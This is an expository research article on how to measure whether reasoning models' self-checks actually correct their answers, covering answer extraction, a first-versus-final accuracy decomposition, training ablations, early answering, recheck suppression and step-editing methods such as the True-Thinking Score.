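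The raters saw only what the extractor had marked, so their judgement doesn't show how many answers it missed. Kang and colleagues tried two extractor models with two prompts each and got similar positions for the first answer, but all four versions could have missed the same answers. Cheng and colleagues measured misses by labelling 60 traces by hand, and their procedure found 79% of the answers in mathematics and 91% in multiple-choice questions. Those figures are probably too high, because they had used the same traces to improve the prompt. A missed first answer can hide a real correction. If the extractor misses 359 in the correcting pencil trace, only 369 remains and the answer seems not to have changed.

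Repeated answers also distort the shares of confirmatory and corrective pairs. A model that writes "So the answer is 10. Therefore, I believe the answer is 10" produces a confirmatory pair with no checking in between. A trace with the candidates 359, 369, 369 and 369 has one corrective pair out of three, but one out of one if the tester merges repeats. The "over 90% confirmatory" figure therefore partly reflects how often models repeat themselves. Comparing the first answer with the final one avoids this problem.

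A model may settle on its answer well before first writing it, as the internal estimates of Li and colleagues suggested. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tested this more directly by making models answer after each reasoning step. In about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never differed from the one the model gave with no reasoning. In these cases, the model had its answer before it wrote any of the text, but the count would still treat everything up to the first written answer as the working that produced it, and only the rest as checking.

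The count's largest omission is checking that happens before the first answer. Suppose the pencil trace ran "17 × 24 is 398. Wait, that's 408. Taking away 39 leaves 369." The model has caught its slip, but the trace has one candidate and no pairs, so the count records no check. Such checks are common. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, which includes them, reflective steps often made up a third or more of a trace, and 40–58% of those written by Qwen3-8B were rechecks of earlier results. Most of the rechecks changed nothing. But *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a trace depend on one another, found that when a local check explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to lead to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). A model that checks each line as it goes could therefore appear never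 to correct itself, while one that fixes a quick first guess would appear good at self-correction, even if both are equally accurate.

### Why the count is not yet a test

Even with a perfect extractor, the count uses only finished traces, so it has no second run without the later text for comparison. If the model also tends to continue after shaky answers and stop after solid ones, the corrective share depends on that tendency as well as on the quality of the checks.

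A low count also doesn't show that a model can't correct itself. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to repair a wrong answer, cut each trace after that answer, and prompted the model to work out why it had gone wrong and consider alternatives. The model then reached the right answer in 43 of them. The prompt may not account for all 43 corrections. The cases were chosen because the first attempt at repair had failed, and a fresh attempt without the prompt would probably have succeeded in some.

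For one model, Qwen3-8B, the count can be compared directly with an intervention. When Kang and colleagues stopped the model at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points gained from later reflections according to the count.

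## Splitting a training gain into better first answers and successful self-correction

After training, a reasoning model usually scores higher and often writes more checks. To find out how much of the gain comes from those checks, a tester can compare the model's first answers with its final answers, both before and after training.

### The identity

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The repair rate, ρ, is the share of wrong first answers that end right, and the spoiling rate, δ, is the share of right first answers that end wrong. A final answer is right either because the first answer was right and survived, or because it was wrong and the model repaired it:

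final accuracy = a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)ρ = a + (1 − a)ρ − aδ

The last two terms are the net gain from everything the model writes after its first answer.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems. Before training, 600 first answers and 610 final answers are right. After training, 720 first answers are right. The model then corrects 28 of the 280 wrong answers and changes 7 of the 720 right answers to wrong ones, so 720 + 28 − 7 = 741 final answers are right.

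| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 600 | 720 | +120 |
| Repairs minus spoiled answers | 10 | 21 | +11 |
| Final answers right | 610 | 741 | +131 |

Of the total gain of 13.1 points, 12.0 come from better first answers and 1.1 from correction.

This split slightly understates the improvement in checking, because better first answers leave fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. If the 10 net corrections before training were 20 repairs and 10 spoiled answers, the repair rate was 5% and the spoiling rate was 1.7%. At those rates, the trained model would have repaired 14 answers and spoiled 12, a net gain of 2. It actually gained 21, so better checking added 19 right answers. By this calculation, 11.2 points come from first answers and 1.9 from checking. The figures depend on the order of the steps, and applying the new rates to the old first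 answers gives 2.4 points for checking. The simple split is easier to compute, but a tester who uses it should also report the two rates.

*Confident First, Reflective Second* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes the same identity as ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a. At the trained model's rates, raising first-answer accuracy by one point raises final accuracy by 1 − 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.89 points. Raising the repair rate by one point adds only 0.28 points, because only 28% of first answers are wrong. So when most first answers are already right, a model rewarded only for final answers gains more from improving its first answers than from improving its repair rate by the same amount.

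### What reinforcement learning changed

Kang and colleagues compared two open MiroMind-M1 models with the same models before reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model and 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.3 and 0.1 points. Better first answers therefore account for about 94% of the larger model's gain and 99% of the smaller model's.

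Both starting models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example traces. The larger one was a distilled DeepSeek model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The comparison therefore measures what reinforcement learning added to models that probably already reflected a good deal, not what happens when a model first learns to reflect.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, made a similar split for two image-reading models that learned to crop and enlarge pictures. They tested each model at 21 points during training, with the tool and without it, on six benchmarks:

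change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without the tool + change in the gap between them

The run without the tool serves as the first answer, so no one needs to search a trace for candidate answers. Most of the improvement from training also appeared without the tool. Ma and colleagues then divided the gap between the two runs into problems that the model solved only with the tool and problems that it solved only without it. Training mainly reduced the second group. It made the tool less harmful but did little to help the model use it to solve problems it otherwise failed.

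### Imitating traces with more checks

Kang and colleagues also tested whether a model learns to correct itself by imitating traces that contain more checking. They chose traces in which DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B had solved a mathematics problem and stated the right answer more than six times. They cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model write the final answer from there. This gave six training sets, which they trimmed to 28 million tokens each. Traces cut earlier were shorter, so the set cut at the first candidate had 6,754 problems and the set cut at the sixth had 3,405.

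They then fine-tuned two ordinary chat models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set. With Qwen3-8B's traces, the models that learned from six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average than those that learned from one. First answers accounted for 3.75 points and reflection for 0.3, even though the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, 2.65 from first answers and 1.15 from reflection. Reflection's share of the gain was 7% with Qwen3-8B's traces and 30% with DeepSeek-R1's, so it is usually small but not always negligible.

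Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking exposes the model to several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it solve new problems at the first attempt, but they didn't test this. The experiment also gave the models little chance to learn to correct mistakes. All the traces ended with a right answer, and the researchers discarded any whose final answer differed from the candidate at the cut, so a trace cut at its first candidate could not contain a wrong answer followed by a correction.

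Their next experiment used about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace with at least one corrective reflection and a trace in which every candidate answer was right. The five training sets contained the same problems and differed only in the share that used the corrective trace. The correction rate here is the probability that the next candidate is right when the current one is wrong.

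| Share of corrective traces | Llama: correction rate | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: correction rate | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither model corrected itself more often when given more examples of correction, which is good evidence that examples alone don't teach a model to correct itself. But the researchers sorted traces only by their candidate answers, so the "all right" traces could still contain mistakes that Qwen3-8B fixed before it reached an answer.

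### Training that does improve correction

These experiments may not show whether models can learn to correct themselves, because none of them trained correction directly. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, and fine-tuning trained models to imitate whole traces, in which a correction is a few lines among thousands. Other training methods have improved correction, in some cases by a lot.

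The clearest case is a model that generates images, then inspects and edits them. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that three rounds of reflection added 2 points to the model's score after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after reinforcement learning, on a 553-prompt test. Most of that improvement came from repairing images rather than from better first images. During training, the share of edits that repaired an image rose from 11% to 38%, and the share of correct images that the model damaged fell from 20% to 10%.

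Lin and colleagues found a smaller effect in a model that answers questions about videos, then may retrieve more frames and revise its answer. Reinforcement learning on the final answer moved the contribution of reflection from −0.3 to +0.5 points on one benchmark, while first-answer accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.3%. The whole 0.7-point gain therefore came from correction, the opposite of the mathematics result. The image model could look at its own finished image, and the video model could look at more frames. A model rereading its own algebra has no new evidence, which may be why it gains less from correction.

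However, a larger correction gain doesn't always mean a better model. When Lin and colleagues changed the training to protect the first answer, first-answer accuracy was 4.1 points higher on average than with ordinary outcome rewards, and final accuracy was 3.7 points higher, so reflection added 0.4 points less.

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes RISE, a method that directly trains a model to verify its own solutions to mathematics problems. The model solves a problem, then receives its solution in a new prompt and scores it. It earns one reward for solving the problem and another for scoring the solution correctly. The researchers compared RISE with the same training without the scoring task, averaging results over five benchmarks.

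| Model size | Solving, without RISE | Solving, with RISE | Scoring, without RISE | Scoring, with RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% |

Part of the large scoring gains comes from the mix of right and wrong solutions. The smallest RISE model solved only 24.4% of the problems, so a judge that called every solution wrong could have scored up to 75.6%, slightly more than the model did. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.2%, while the same judge could have scored at most 57.1% on its solutions. When this model solved each problem four times and weighted its votes by the scores it gave the solutions, accuracy was 1.9 points higher than with a plain majority vote.

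These results don't conflict with the split, because RISE measures whether a model can grade a finished solution in a separate prompt, and a model with that skill may not use it while solving a problem. Liu, Liang and colleagues didn't compare first and final answers, so the extra 0.4 to 1.2 points of solving accuracy could come from either better first answers or successful self-correction.

The RISE paper looks for checks inside the traces by searching for words such as "verify" and "recheck". In the largest model, the share of responses with such words rose from 5.45% to 6.50%, and the accuracy of those responses rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from one of the five benchmarks, where the percentages correspond to 2 right answers out of 23 responses without RISE and 10 out of 26 with it. These counts are too small to show that checking improved.

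In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles step by step. After each step, the model judges whether the step is correct. If it judges the step wrong, it tries again. They prove that, for a simplified version of such tasks, this checking and retrying raises accuracy as long as the model's judgements are better than random guessing.

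Switching off the judging in a trained model shows separately how much learning to check improves the steps themselves and how much the checks help when the model runs. The table gives accuracy on hard problems before any reinforcement learning. "One verdict" means the model gives a single judgement per step, and "detailed" means it judges each part of the step.

| Task and model | Never learned to check | Learned to check, checks off | Learned to check, checks on |
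|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 4 million parameters, one verdict | 37.3% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| Multiplication, 16 million, one verdict | 65.9% | 65.2% | 76.7% |
| Sudoku, 4 million, one verdict | 3.3% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Sudoku, 4 million, detailed | 3.3% | 5.2% | 16.9% |

In the smaller multiplication model, learning to check added 19.6 points even with the checks turned off, and running the checks added another 5.3. This resembles Kang and colleagues' finding that training on reflection mostly improves first answers. But in the larger model, the whole gain came from running the checks.

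Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy further, and in multiplication it did so mainly by improving the steps. The gain from running the checks fell from 5.3 to 3.4 points in the smaller model and from 11.5 to 5.9 in the larger one. In the one-verdict Sudoku model, that gain rose from 5.4 to 9.9 points. These are single training runs without error bars, and the models are far smaller than language models, so the variety of outcomes deserves more weight than the individual figures.

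### Checks hidden inside the first answer

These tiny models do all their checking before they have an answer. Applying the identity to the larger multiplication model would give a first-answer accuracy of 76.7% and a correction gain of zero, even though its checks raise accuracy by 11.5 points.

The same thing can happen in a large model's trace. Jiang and colleagues found that models reflect more often, more completely and more deeply within their first full solution than in later ones. In the first solution, 67.1% of the responses to an error were true corrections and 32.4% were fake ones. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct were the most common responses. So checking works worst in the later solutions, which are the part of the trace counted as checking under the identity. A training gain that falls almost entirely on first answers therefore doesn't rule out that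 the model has learned to correct itself.

The tester can extend the extraction procedure to intermediate results. The extractor marks each line that recomputes or questions an earlier result and records the value before and after the check. A program or a second model then labels the check confirmatory, corrective or harmful, as it does for answers. These labels will be less reliable, because benchmarks supply correct values only for final answers.

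In the worked example, suppose that 60 of the 600 right first answers before training came after a corrected slip, and 150 of the 720 did after training. Right first answers with no such correction rose only from 540 to 570, and those with one account for the other 90 of the 120 extra right first answers. Better checking could therefore explain at most 9 of the 12 points, and perhaps fewer, since the model might have reached the right answer without noticing the slip. Finding out how many of the 90 needed the correction takes an intervention, such as the off switch that Yu, Xia and colleagues used.

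### The errors that remain are harder

Repair rates before and after training aren't directly comparable, because each is computed only on the problems the model first gets wrong, and training changes which problems those are. Training usually turns the easiest of these into correct first answers, so the trained model is left with harder problems to repair.

Suppose that of the 400 wrong first answers before training, 120 were near misses and 280 were on hard problems. The model repaired 18 of the near misses and 2 of the others, for an overall repair rate of 5%. Training then turned the 120 near misses into correct first answers. If the model's ability to correct itself hadn't changed, it would repair about 2 of the remaining 280, and its repair rate would fall to 0.7%. In the example it repaired 28, or 10%, so its repair rate on those 280 problems rose fourteenfold, although the overall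 rate only doubled.

A model can therefore get better at self-correction while its repair rate stays flat. This may apply to the small reflection gains that Kang and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning, because the trained models had fewer and probably harder errors left to repair. It doesn't explain why the correction rate didn't rise in their experiment with corrective traces. The five versions of each model in that experiment had nearly the same accuracy, so they probably failed on similarly hard problems.

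The remedy is to compare the two models on the same problems:

1. Run both models several times on every problem, and keep the problems on which each model sometimes gives a wrong first answer.
2. Run both models again on those problems, and compute each model's repair rate separately for each problem.
3. Average the rates over the problems, giving each problem the same weight for both models.

Step 2 needs fresh runs because a problem can qualify through one unlucky attempt, and it will then look easier the next time regardless of the effect of training. The method drops every problem that the trained model always gets right on the first attempt, so the starting benchmark must be large. A tester should measure the spoiling rate the same way, using problems on which both models sometimes get the first answer right.

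A stricter version cuts traces just after a wrong first answer and has both models continue from each cut several times, so that they start from the same working and the same mistake. The traces should come from both models, because otherwise one model would always be continuing text that may not resemble its own. If the trained model corrects more answers than the other in both sets of traces, training has improved its ability to correct. If it does so only in its own traces, the improvement may come from a change in the kind of mistakes it makes.

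## Stopping the trace before the check

Counting answer changes shows what happened in a trace, but not what the model would have answered without the later text. To find that out, a tester can cut the trace at a chosen point and make the model answer immediately, which produces a forced answer.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the problem without interference and save the whole trace.
2. Choose a cut point, such as the end of the line that states the first answer, and delete everything after it.
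3. Close the reasoning with the model's own end marker, the token it writes when it finishes reasoning. If needed, add a cue such as "The final answer is".
4. Let the model write its answer.
5. Compare this forced answer with the answer of the uncut trace, and compare both with the correct answer.

Suppose the tester takes the pencil trace in which the model corrects 359 to 369, cuts it just after 359, and forces an answer. If the answer is 359, the later recheck changed the final answer in that trace. If it is 369, the model could fix the mistake without the recheck.

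When a model is forced to answer early and gets it wrong, the full trace might have ended wrong too. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) therefore calls a wrong exit premature only if the full trace reaches the right answer. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a system that cancels reasoning once it accepts an intermediate answer made 25 wrong exits on 768 questions, and continuing would have corrected only two of them. Each cancelled trace exactly matched the start of its full trace, so chance differences between separate attempts could not affect the comparison.

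Stopping a trace early can also preserve a right answer that the model would later have changed to a wrong one. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, found 216 cases in which a stopping rule accepted an answer that the model changed later in the full trace. Stopping early prevented a correction in 155 of them and kept a right answer from turning wrong in 16, for a net loss of 139 right answers. In the other 45, both answers were wrong.

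### Early answering and its successors

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, which they called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter assistant model reason step by step about multiple-choice questions from eight tests, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer each time. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

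These figures measure how often the reasoning affected the answer, not how often it helped. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other test except AQuA, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. The reasoning averaged four sentences, which leaves little room for checks, so the cuts mostly removed steps toward the answer.

Later researchers applied the method to models that write thousands of tokens and often recheck themselves. Many of these researchers wanted to save tokens by stopping a model as soon as its answer was ready, and most of the evidence on how stopping early affects accuracy comes from their work. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys these stopping methods and compares them on five reasoning models, with tasks in mathematics, science, programming and factual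 knowledge.

### Where to cut

Cutting the trace at the first candidate answer removes all the later reflections, so it measures their combined effect. Cutting just before one reflection removes that reflection and everything after it. To isolate a single reflection, a tester can force an answer just before it and another just after it. If the two answers differ, for example 359 and 369, that reflection was enough to change the answer the model would give. To test a tool call, the tester can likewise cut just before and just after it.

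Cutting the trace before the first candidate answer removes unfinished working as well as checks. Mo and colleagues asked a distilled DeepSeek model for its current answer every 64 tokens on 500 mathematics problems. At the first point where three answers in a row agreed and the text showed no hesitation, the answers were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the full traces. Much of that 40-point gap probably comes from unfinished working, so it is weak evidence about the value of checks.

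The accuracy lost by stopping early depends on the stopping rule as well as on the checks it removes. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 rules that stop when repeated forced answers agree, and the best rule that saved 28% of tokens lost 6.0 points of accuracy. DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in the reasoning, lost 0.5 points for the same saving.

### Closing the reasoning

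*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) closes a trace by inserting the end marker, adding the start of a sentence that gives the final answer, and allowing at most 64 more tokens, which leaves almost no room for further working. When Kang and colleagues cut traces to make training data, they inserted only the end marker and let the model write its usual final response.

With the looser method, the model may keep reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often a model carried on after an inserted end marker and later wrote a second one. When they used DEER to choose the cuts, this happened in 1.3% of answers from Qwen3-14B, 16.3% from a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model and 33.9% from QwQ-32B. On one set of mathematics problems, the distilled model never did this when it ended its own reasoning, but it did so in about 40%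 of the cases where the cut removed at least nine tenths of the reasoning.

The extra reasoning seems to help. Koh and colleagues increased the distilled model's attention to the inserted marker, which usually made it stop properly. Among the 178 answers where it had previously kept reasoning, correct answers fell from 155 to 135. The altered attention itself could explain some of the drop, though accuracy rose slightly on the answers where the model had already stopped cleanly.

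A tester who leaves the model room to write may underestimate the effect of a check, because the model can redo the check in its final response. The tester can detect this by counting second end markers and measuring the length of the forced answers. The strict method avoids this problem but relies more on the cue, whose wording can also change the answer.

### One answer or several

A single forced answer can mislead because the model might answer differently on another attempt. Suppose the tester collects eight forced answers after 359 and gets 359 seven times and the correct answer, 369, once. The chance of a right answer at that point is then about 1 in 8. The uncut trace is also only one attempt, so the tester should let the model continue normally from the same point eight times. If it reaches 369 in seven of those, the later text raised the chance of a right answer from about 1 in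 8 to about 7 in 8.

Nguyen and colleagues also collect eight answers at each cut, and they choose the cuts at random. They found that accuracy sometimes fell later in a trace by more than their model of random variation predicted. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026), which takes one forced answer per cut, notes that an early correct answer shows that the model can recover the answer at that point, but not that it will keep it. The first correct forced answer is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the trace was useless.

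Even the most probable answer can change briefly and then change back. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* records the most probable answer after every sentence, and it found about three of these short-lived changes per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. To filter them out, it accepts a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences in a row. A tester who compares only two cuts can't do that, which is another reason to collect several answers at each cut.

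When a question has only a few possible answers, the tester can use their probabilities. Boppana and colleagues cut traces on multiple-choice questions and recorded the model's probabilities for the four options. This can detect a check that raises the probability of the right option from 0.55 to 0.95, which comparing answers would miss. The method works badly for long answers such as programs, which averaged about 600 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests and usually began with standard template code. Nguyen and colleagues allowed five times as many tokens for provisional answers on programming tasks.

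### Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer

Kang and colleagues cut traces short to save tokens on the same five mathematics benchmarks they used for their count. They trained a small detector model to read the problem and one sentence of the trace and judge whether that sentence contains a candidate answer. When the detector finds the first such sentence, the reasoning ends and Qwen3-8B writes its final answer.

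They also trained a controller that reads only the problem and predicts whether the trace will contain a correction. If it predicts one, Qwen3-8B may continue to its third candidate answer. The last column of the table shows the gain from reflection according to the count.

| Benchmark | Full trace (%) | Stopped at first detected answer (%) | Loss (points) | Tokens saved (%) | Loss with controller (points) | Counted gain from reflection (points) |
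|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 4.2 | 28.7 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 5.8 | 23.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| AMC | 93.0 | 90.0 | 3.0 | 36.5 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Math500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 3.0 | 49.4 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2 | 76.9 | 3.3 | 28.4 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Average | 84.7 | 80.9 | 3.8 | 29.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The controller saved 24.5% of tokens on average. Changing the thresholds of the two small models shifted the result from a 12.0% saving with a 1-point loss to a 40.7% saving with an 8.1-point loss.

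A 3-point loss in accuracy can more than double the error rate. On Math500, stopping early raised it from 2.6% to 5.6%.

### Why rare corrections still cost points

Over 90% of reflections confirm the answer, yet cutting them lowers the score by three to six points. As with the counted gain, this is because a trace has about four reflections and the cut removes all of them.

If stopping at the first answer simply returned that answer, the loss on each benchmark would equal the counted gain in the last column. The averages are close, with a loss of 3.8 points and a counted gain of 3.5, but the two differ much more on individual benchmarks. On AIME 2024 the loss was 4.2 points and the counted gain was 0.4, while on Olympiad Bench the loss was 3.3 and the counted gain was 7.6.

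One possible explanation for the losses is that corrections happen mostly on hard problems. The largest loss was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-8B scored lowest, which fits this explanation. The counted gains don't fit it, because they were 5.2 points on Math500, the easiest set, and almost zero on AIME 2024.

Detector errors could explain the AIME results. Qwen3-8B's first answers on AIME 2024 were right 81.7% of the time, but the stopped runs scored only 77.9%. Losing the later checks can't explain that gap, because the first answers came before them. The detector may have mistaken an intermediate result for an answer and cut off the working, as if it had stopped the pencil trace at 408. A detector that wrongly flagged only one line in 1,000 would stop 18% of traces too early if each had 200 lines before its first answer. Chance may also play a part, as AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

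On Math500 and Olympiad Bench, the stopped runs scored 2.2 and 4.2 points higher than the first answers. The detector may have missed some first answers and let the model continue and correct them. The model may also have corrected its answer while writing the final response, or the extractor may have marked some incomplete first answers as wrong, an error that is most likely on Olympiad Bench.

A tester could remove the detector's errors by cutting saved traces at the lines where the extractor found the first answers. If a loss of about 4 points on AIME 2024 remained, the false-alarm explanation would be wrong. Kang and colleagues' figures alone don't show how much of the loss on each benchmark comes from missing checks.

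### The selection effect in the 0.5% figure

Kang and colleagues report another result that seems to contradict the 3.8-point loss. In less than 0.5% of the traces they cut to make their training sets, the final answer differed from the candidate at the cut. They conclude that once a model settles on an answer, stopping it reliably gives that answer.

This figure applies only to traces that ended with the right answer and had stated that answer more than six times. Qwen3-8B stated an average of only 4.3 candidates per trace on AIME 2024, so a typical trace there would not have qualified. The selection also excludes every trace that ended with a wrong answer, where the model may be least settled on its answer.

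The two figures also come from different comparisons. The 0.5% figure compares the forced answer with the answer the model had just written, so it shows that the model usually repeats itself when stopped. The 3.8-point loss compares accuracy with and without the later text. Suppose a model states 359 and repeats it when stopped, but would have corrected it to 369 if allowed to continue. This counts as no change in the first comparison but as a lost correct answer in the second.

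To measure repetition without this selection, a tester would cut every trace at its first candidate answer and report how often the final answer differs, separately for right and wrong candidates. The answer could change much more often when the candidate is wrong, because the model may notice the error as it writes up the solution.

### Suppressing rechecks but letting the model continue

Stopping at the first answer keeps all the checks the model made while working towards it, and removes any new approach the model might try afterwards. *Self-Verification Dilemma* tests a narrower intervention. When a small classifier detects a sentence that starts a recheck of an earlier result, the software inserts a sentence telling the model that no more checking is needed and that it should go on to the next step. The model then continues reasoning. The software doesn't interrupt attempts to rethink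 the whole approach.

The paper compares two versions of this intervention. Full suppression intervenes on every recheck the classifier finds. Selective suppression first looks up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 earlier ones that another model had labelled necessary or unnecessary. It intervenes only if more than 80% of those 30 were labelled unnecessary. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

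| Model | Accuracy, normal (%) | Accuracy, full suppression (%) | Accuracy, selective suppression (%) | Tokens saved, full (%) | Tokens saved, selective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9 | 81.2 | 83.5 | 12.7 | 8.9 |

Full suppression lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The paper contrasts this with the 3.8 points that Qwen3-8B lost when Kang and colleagues cut its traces at the first answer, and suggests that cutting removes useful rethinking. But the 3.8-point figure comes from Kang and colleagues' paper, which used a different set of AMC problems, and on which Qwen3-8B's normal accuracy was 84.7%. Cutting at the first answer also saved far more tokens than full suppression. At the settings where Kang and colleagues saved 12.0% of tokens, they lost about 1 point,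 which is no worse than full suppression. The comparison therefore doesn't show that cutting at the first answer lowers accuracy more for the same token saving.

The difference between full and selective suppression is more informative, because both come from the same experiment. For Qwen3-8B, selective suppression removed 975 tokens per trace with no loss of accuracy. Full suppression removed another 315 tokens, and accuracy was 1.9 points lower. This suggests that a small share of the rechecks provides most of the benefit, and similar past cases can help identify those rechecks.

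The apparent accuracy gains from selective suppression are less well supported. Qwen3-8B's largest gain, 3.1 points on the AMC problems, amounts to five traces out of 160. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B gained 2.3 points, but the other two models lost 2.9 points each. The results are better evidence that many rechecks are unnecessary than that removing them improves accuracy.

Full suppression also doesn't remove all checking. The model sometimes starts another recheck right after the inserted sentence, and the software lets rechecks through for the next three steps to avoid a loop. The classifier can also miss a recheck if the model doesn't write that it is rechecking. If the remaining checks were useful, the total effect of rechecking is larger than the 1.4 to 2.5 points that the models lost.

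## Changing or deleting a checking step and letting the model continue

Cutting a trace removes a check and everything after it. To examine one check more closely, a tester can edit only that step, keep the text before it unchanged, and let the model continue.

### Three edits

In the pencil trace, the model first gets 359, then changes it to 369 after a recheck. The tester can delete the recheck, replace it with a wrong version ("which makes 418. Taking away 39 leaves 379"), or have the model write a different step in its place.

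| Edit | If the final answer changes | If the final answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the check | The model needed it at that point, or the gap confused the model | Other text led to the same answer, or the model wrote the check again |
| Replace it with a wrong version | The model used the result of the check | The model ignored the check, or noticed the mistake and fixed it |
| Replace it with a different step the model might have written | The check led to an answer that the alternatives reach less often | The model tends to reach the same answer whichever step it writes |

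If the answer stays the same after a checking step is deleted, that is weak evidence that the check was useless. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) edited single steps in four ways, including deletion, and left the rest of the reasoning in place. The edit had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases, which the paper attributes to redundancy in the reasoning. In the pencil trace, the model could copy the answer if the tester deleted the recheck but left "The answer is 369". The tester should therefore also remove everything after the edit. Even then, models often bring a deleted idea back later, as *Thought Branches* (2025) found.

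*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) removes the later text in this way. It takes questions that the model answered correctly, changes one step, cuts the trace right after that step and has the model continue. There are three outcomes. In "error propagation" the model ends with a wrong answer, in "self-correction" it fixes the planted error, and in "silent bypass" it reaches the right answer without dealing with the error. A tester who looks only at final answers can't tell self-correction from silent bypass. The paper avoids the simpler method of showing the model the whole edited trace and asking for an answer in a new turn, because the model could then solve the problem again from the question.

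A changed answer can also be misleading, because the edit may simply have confused the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) addresses this by making each edit imply a known target answer and checking whether the model gives that answer. If the altered recheck arrives at 379 and the model answers 379, it almost certainly used the recheck, whereas an answer of 412 means the edit disturbed the model in some other way.

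### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues measure the effect of each sentence in a trace with their True-Thinking Score, which they introduced in October 2025 and extended to newer models in 2026. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model and record y*, its answer after the full reasoning.
2. Alter one sentence by adding a small random offset, from −3 to 3, to the numbers in it. If it contains no numbers, delete it.
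3. Add the words "The final result is" directly after the sentence, and read off the probability that the model gives to y*. Do this with the original sentence and with the altered one.
4. Repeat step 3 with the numbers in all the earlier sentences altered too.

The probability with the original sentence minus the probability with the altered one is the sentence's necessity in step 3 and its sufficiency in step 4. The score is the average of their sizes:

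True-Thinking Score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

Suppose the step is the recheck in the repeating pencil trace, where the model had 369 from the start, and the probabilities of 369 are as follows:

| | Recheck intact | Recheck altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is (0.04 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.32. Necessity alone would suggest that the recheck hardly matters, because the earlier working already gives 369, but sufficiency shows that the model would rely on the recheck if that working were wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that the two measures also often disagree about the same step in real traces.

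They call a step "decorative" if it has minimal effect on the answer, which in practice means a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification. In one trace, a model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out the same number to more decimal places. Every sentence of that recheck scored below 0.005.

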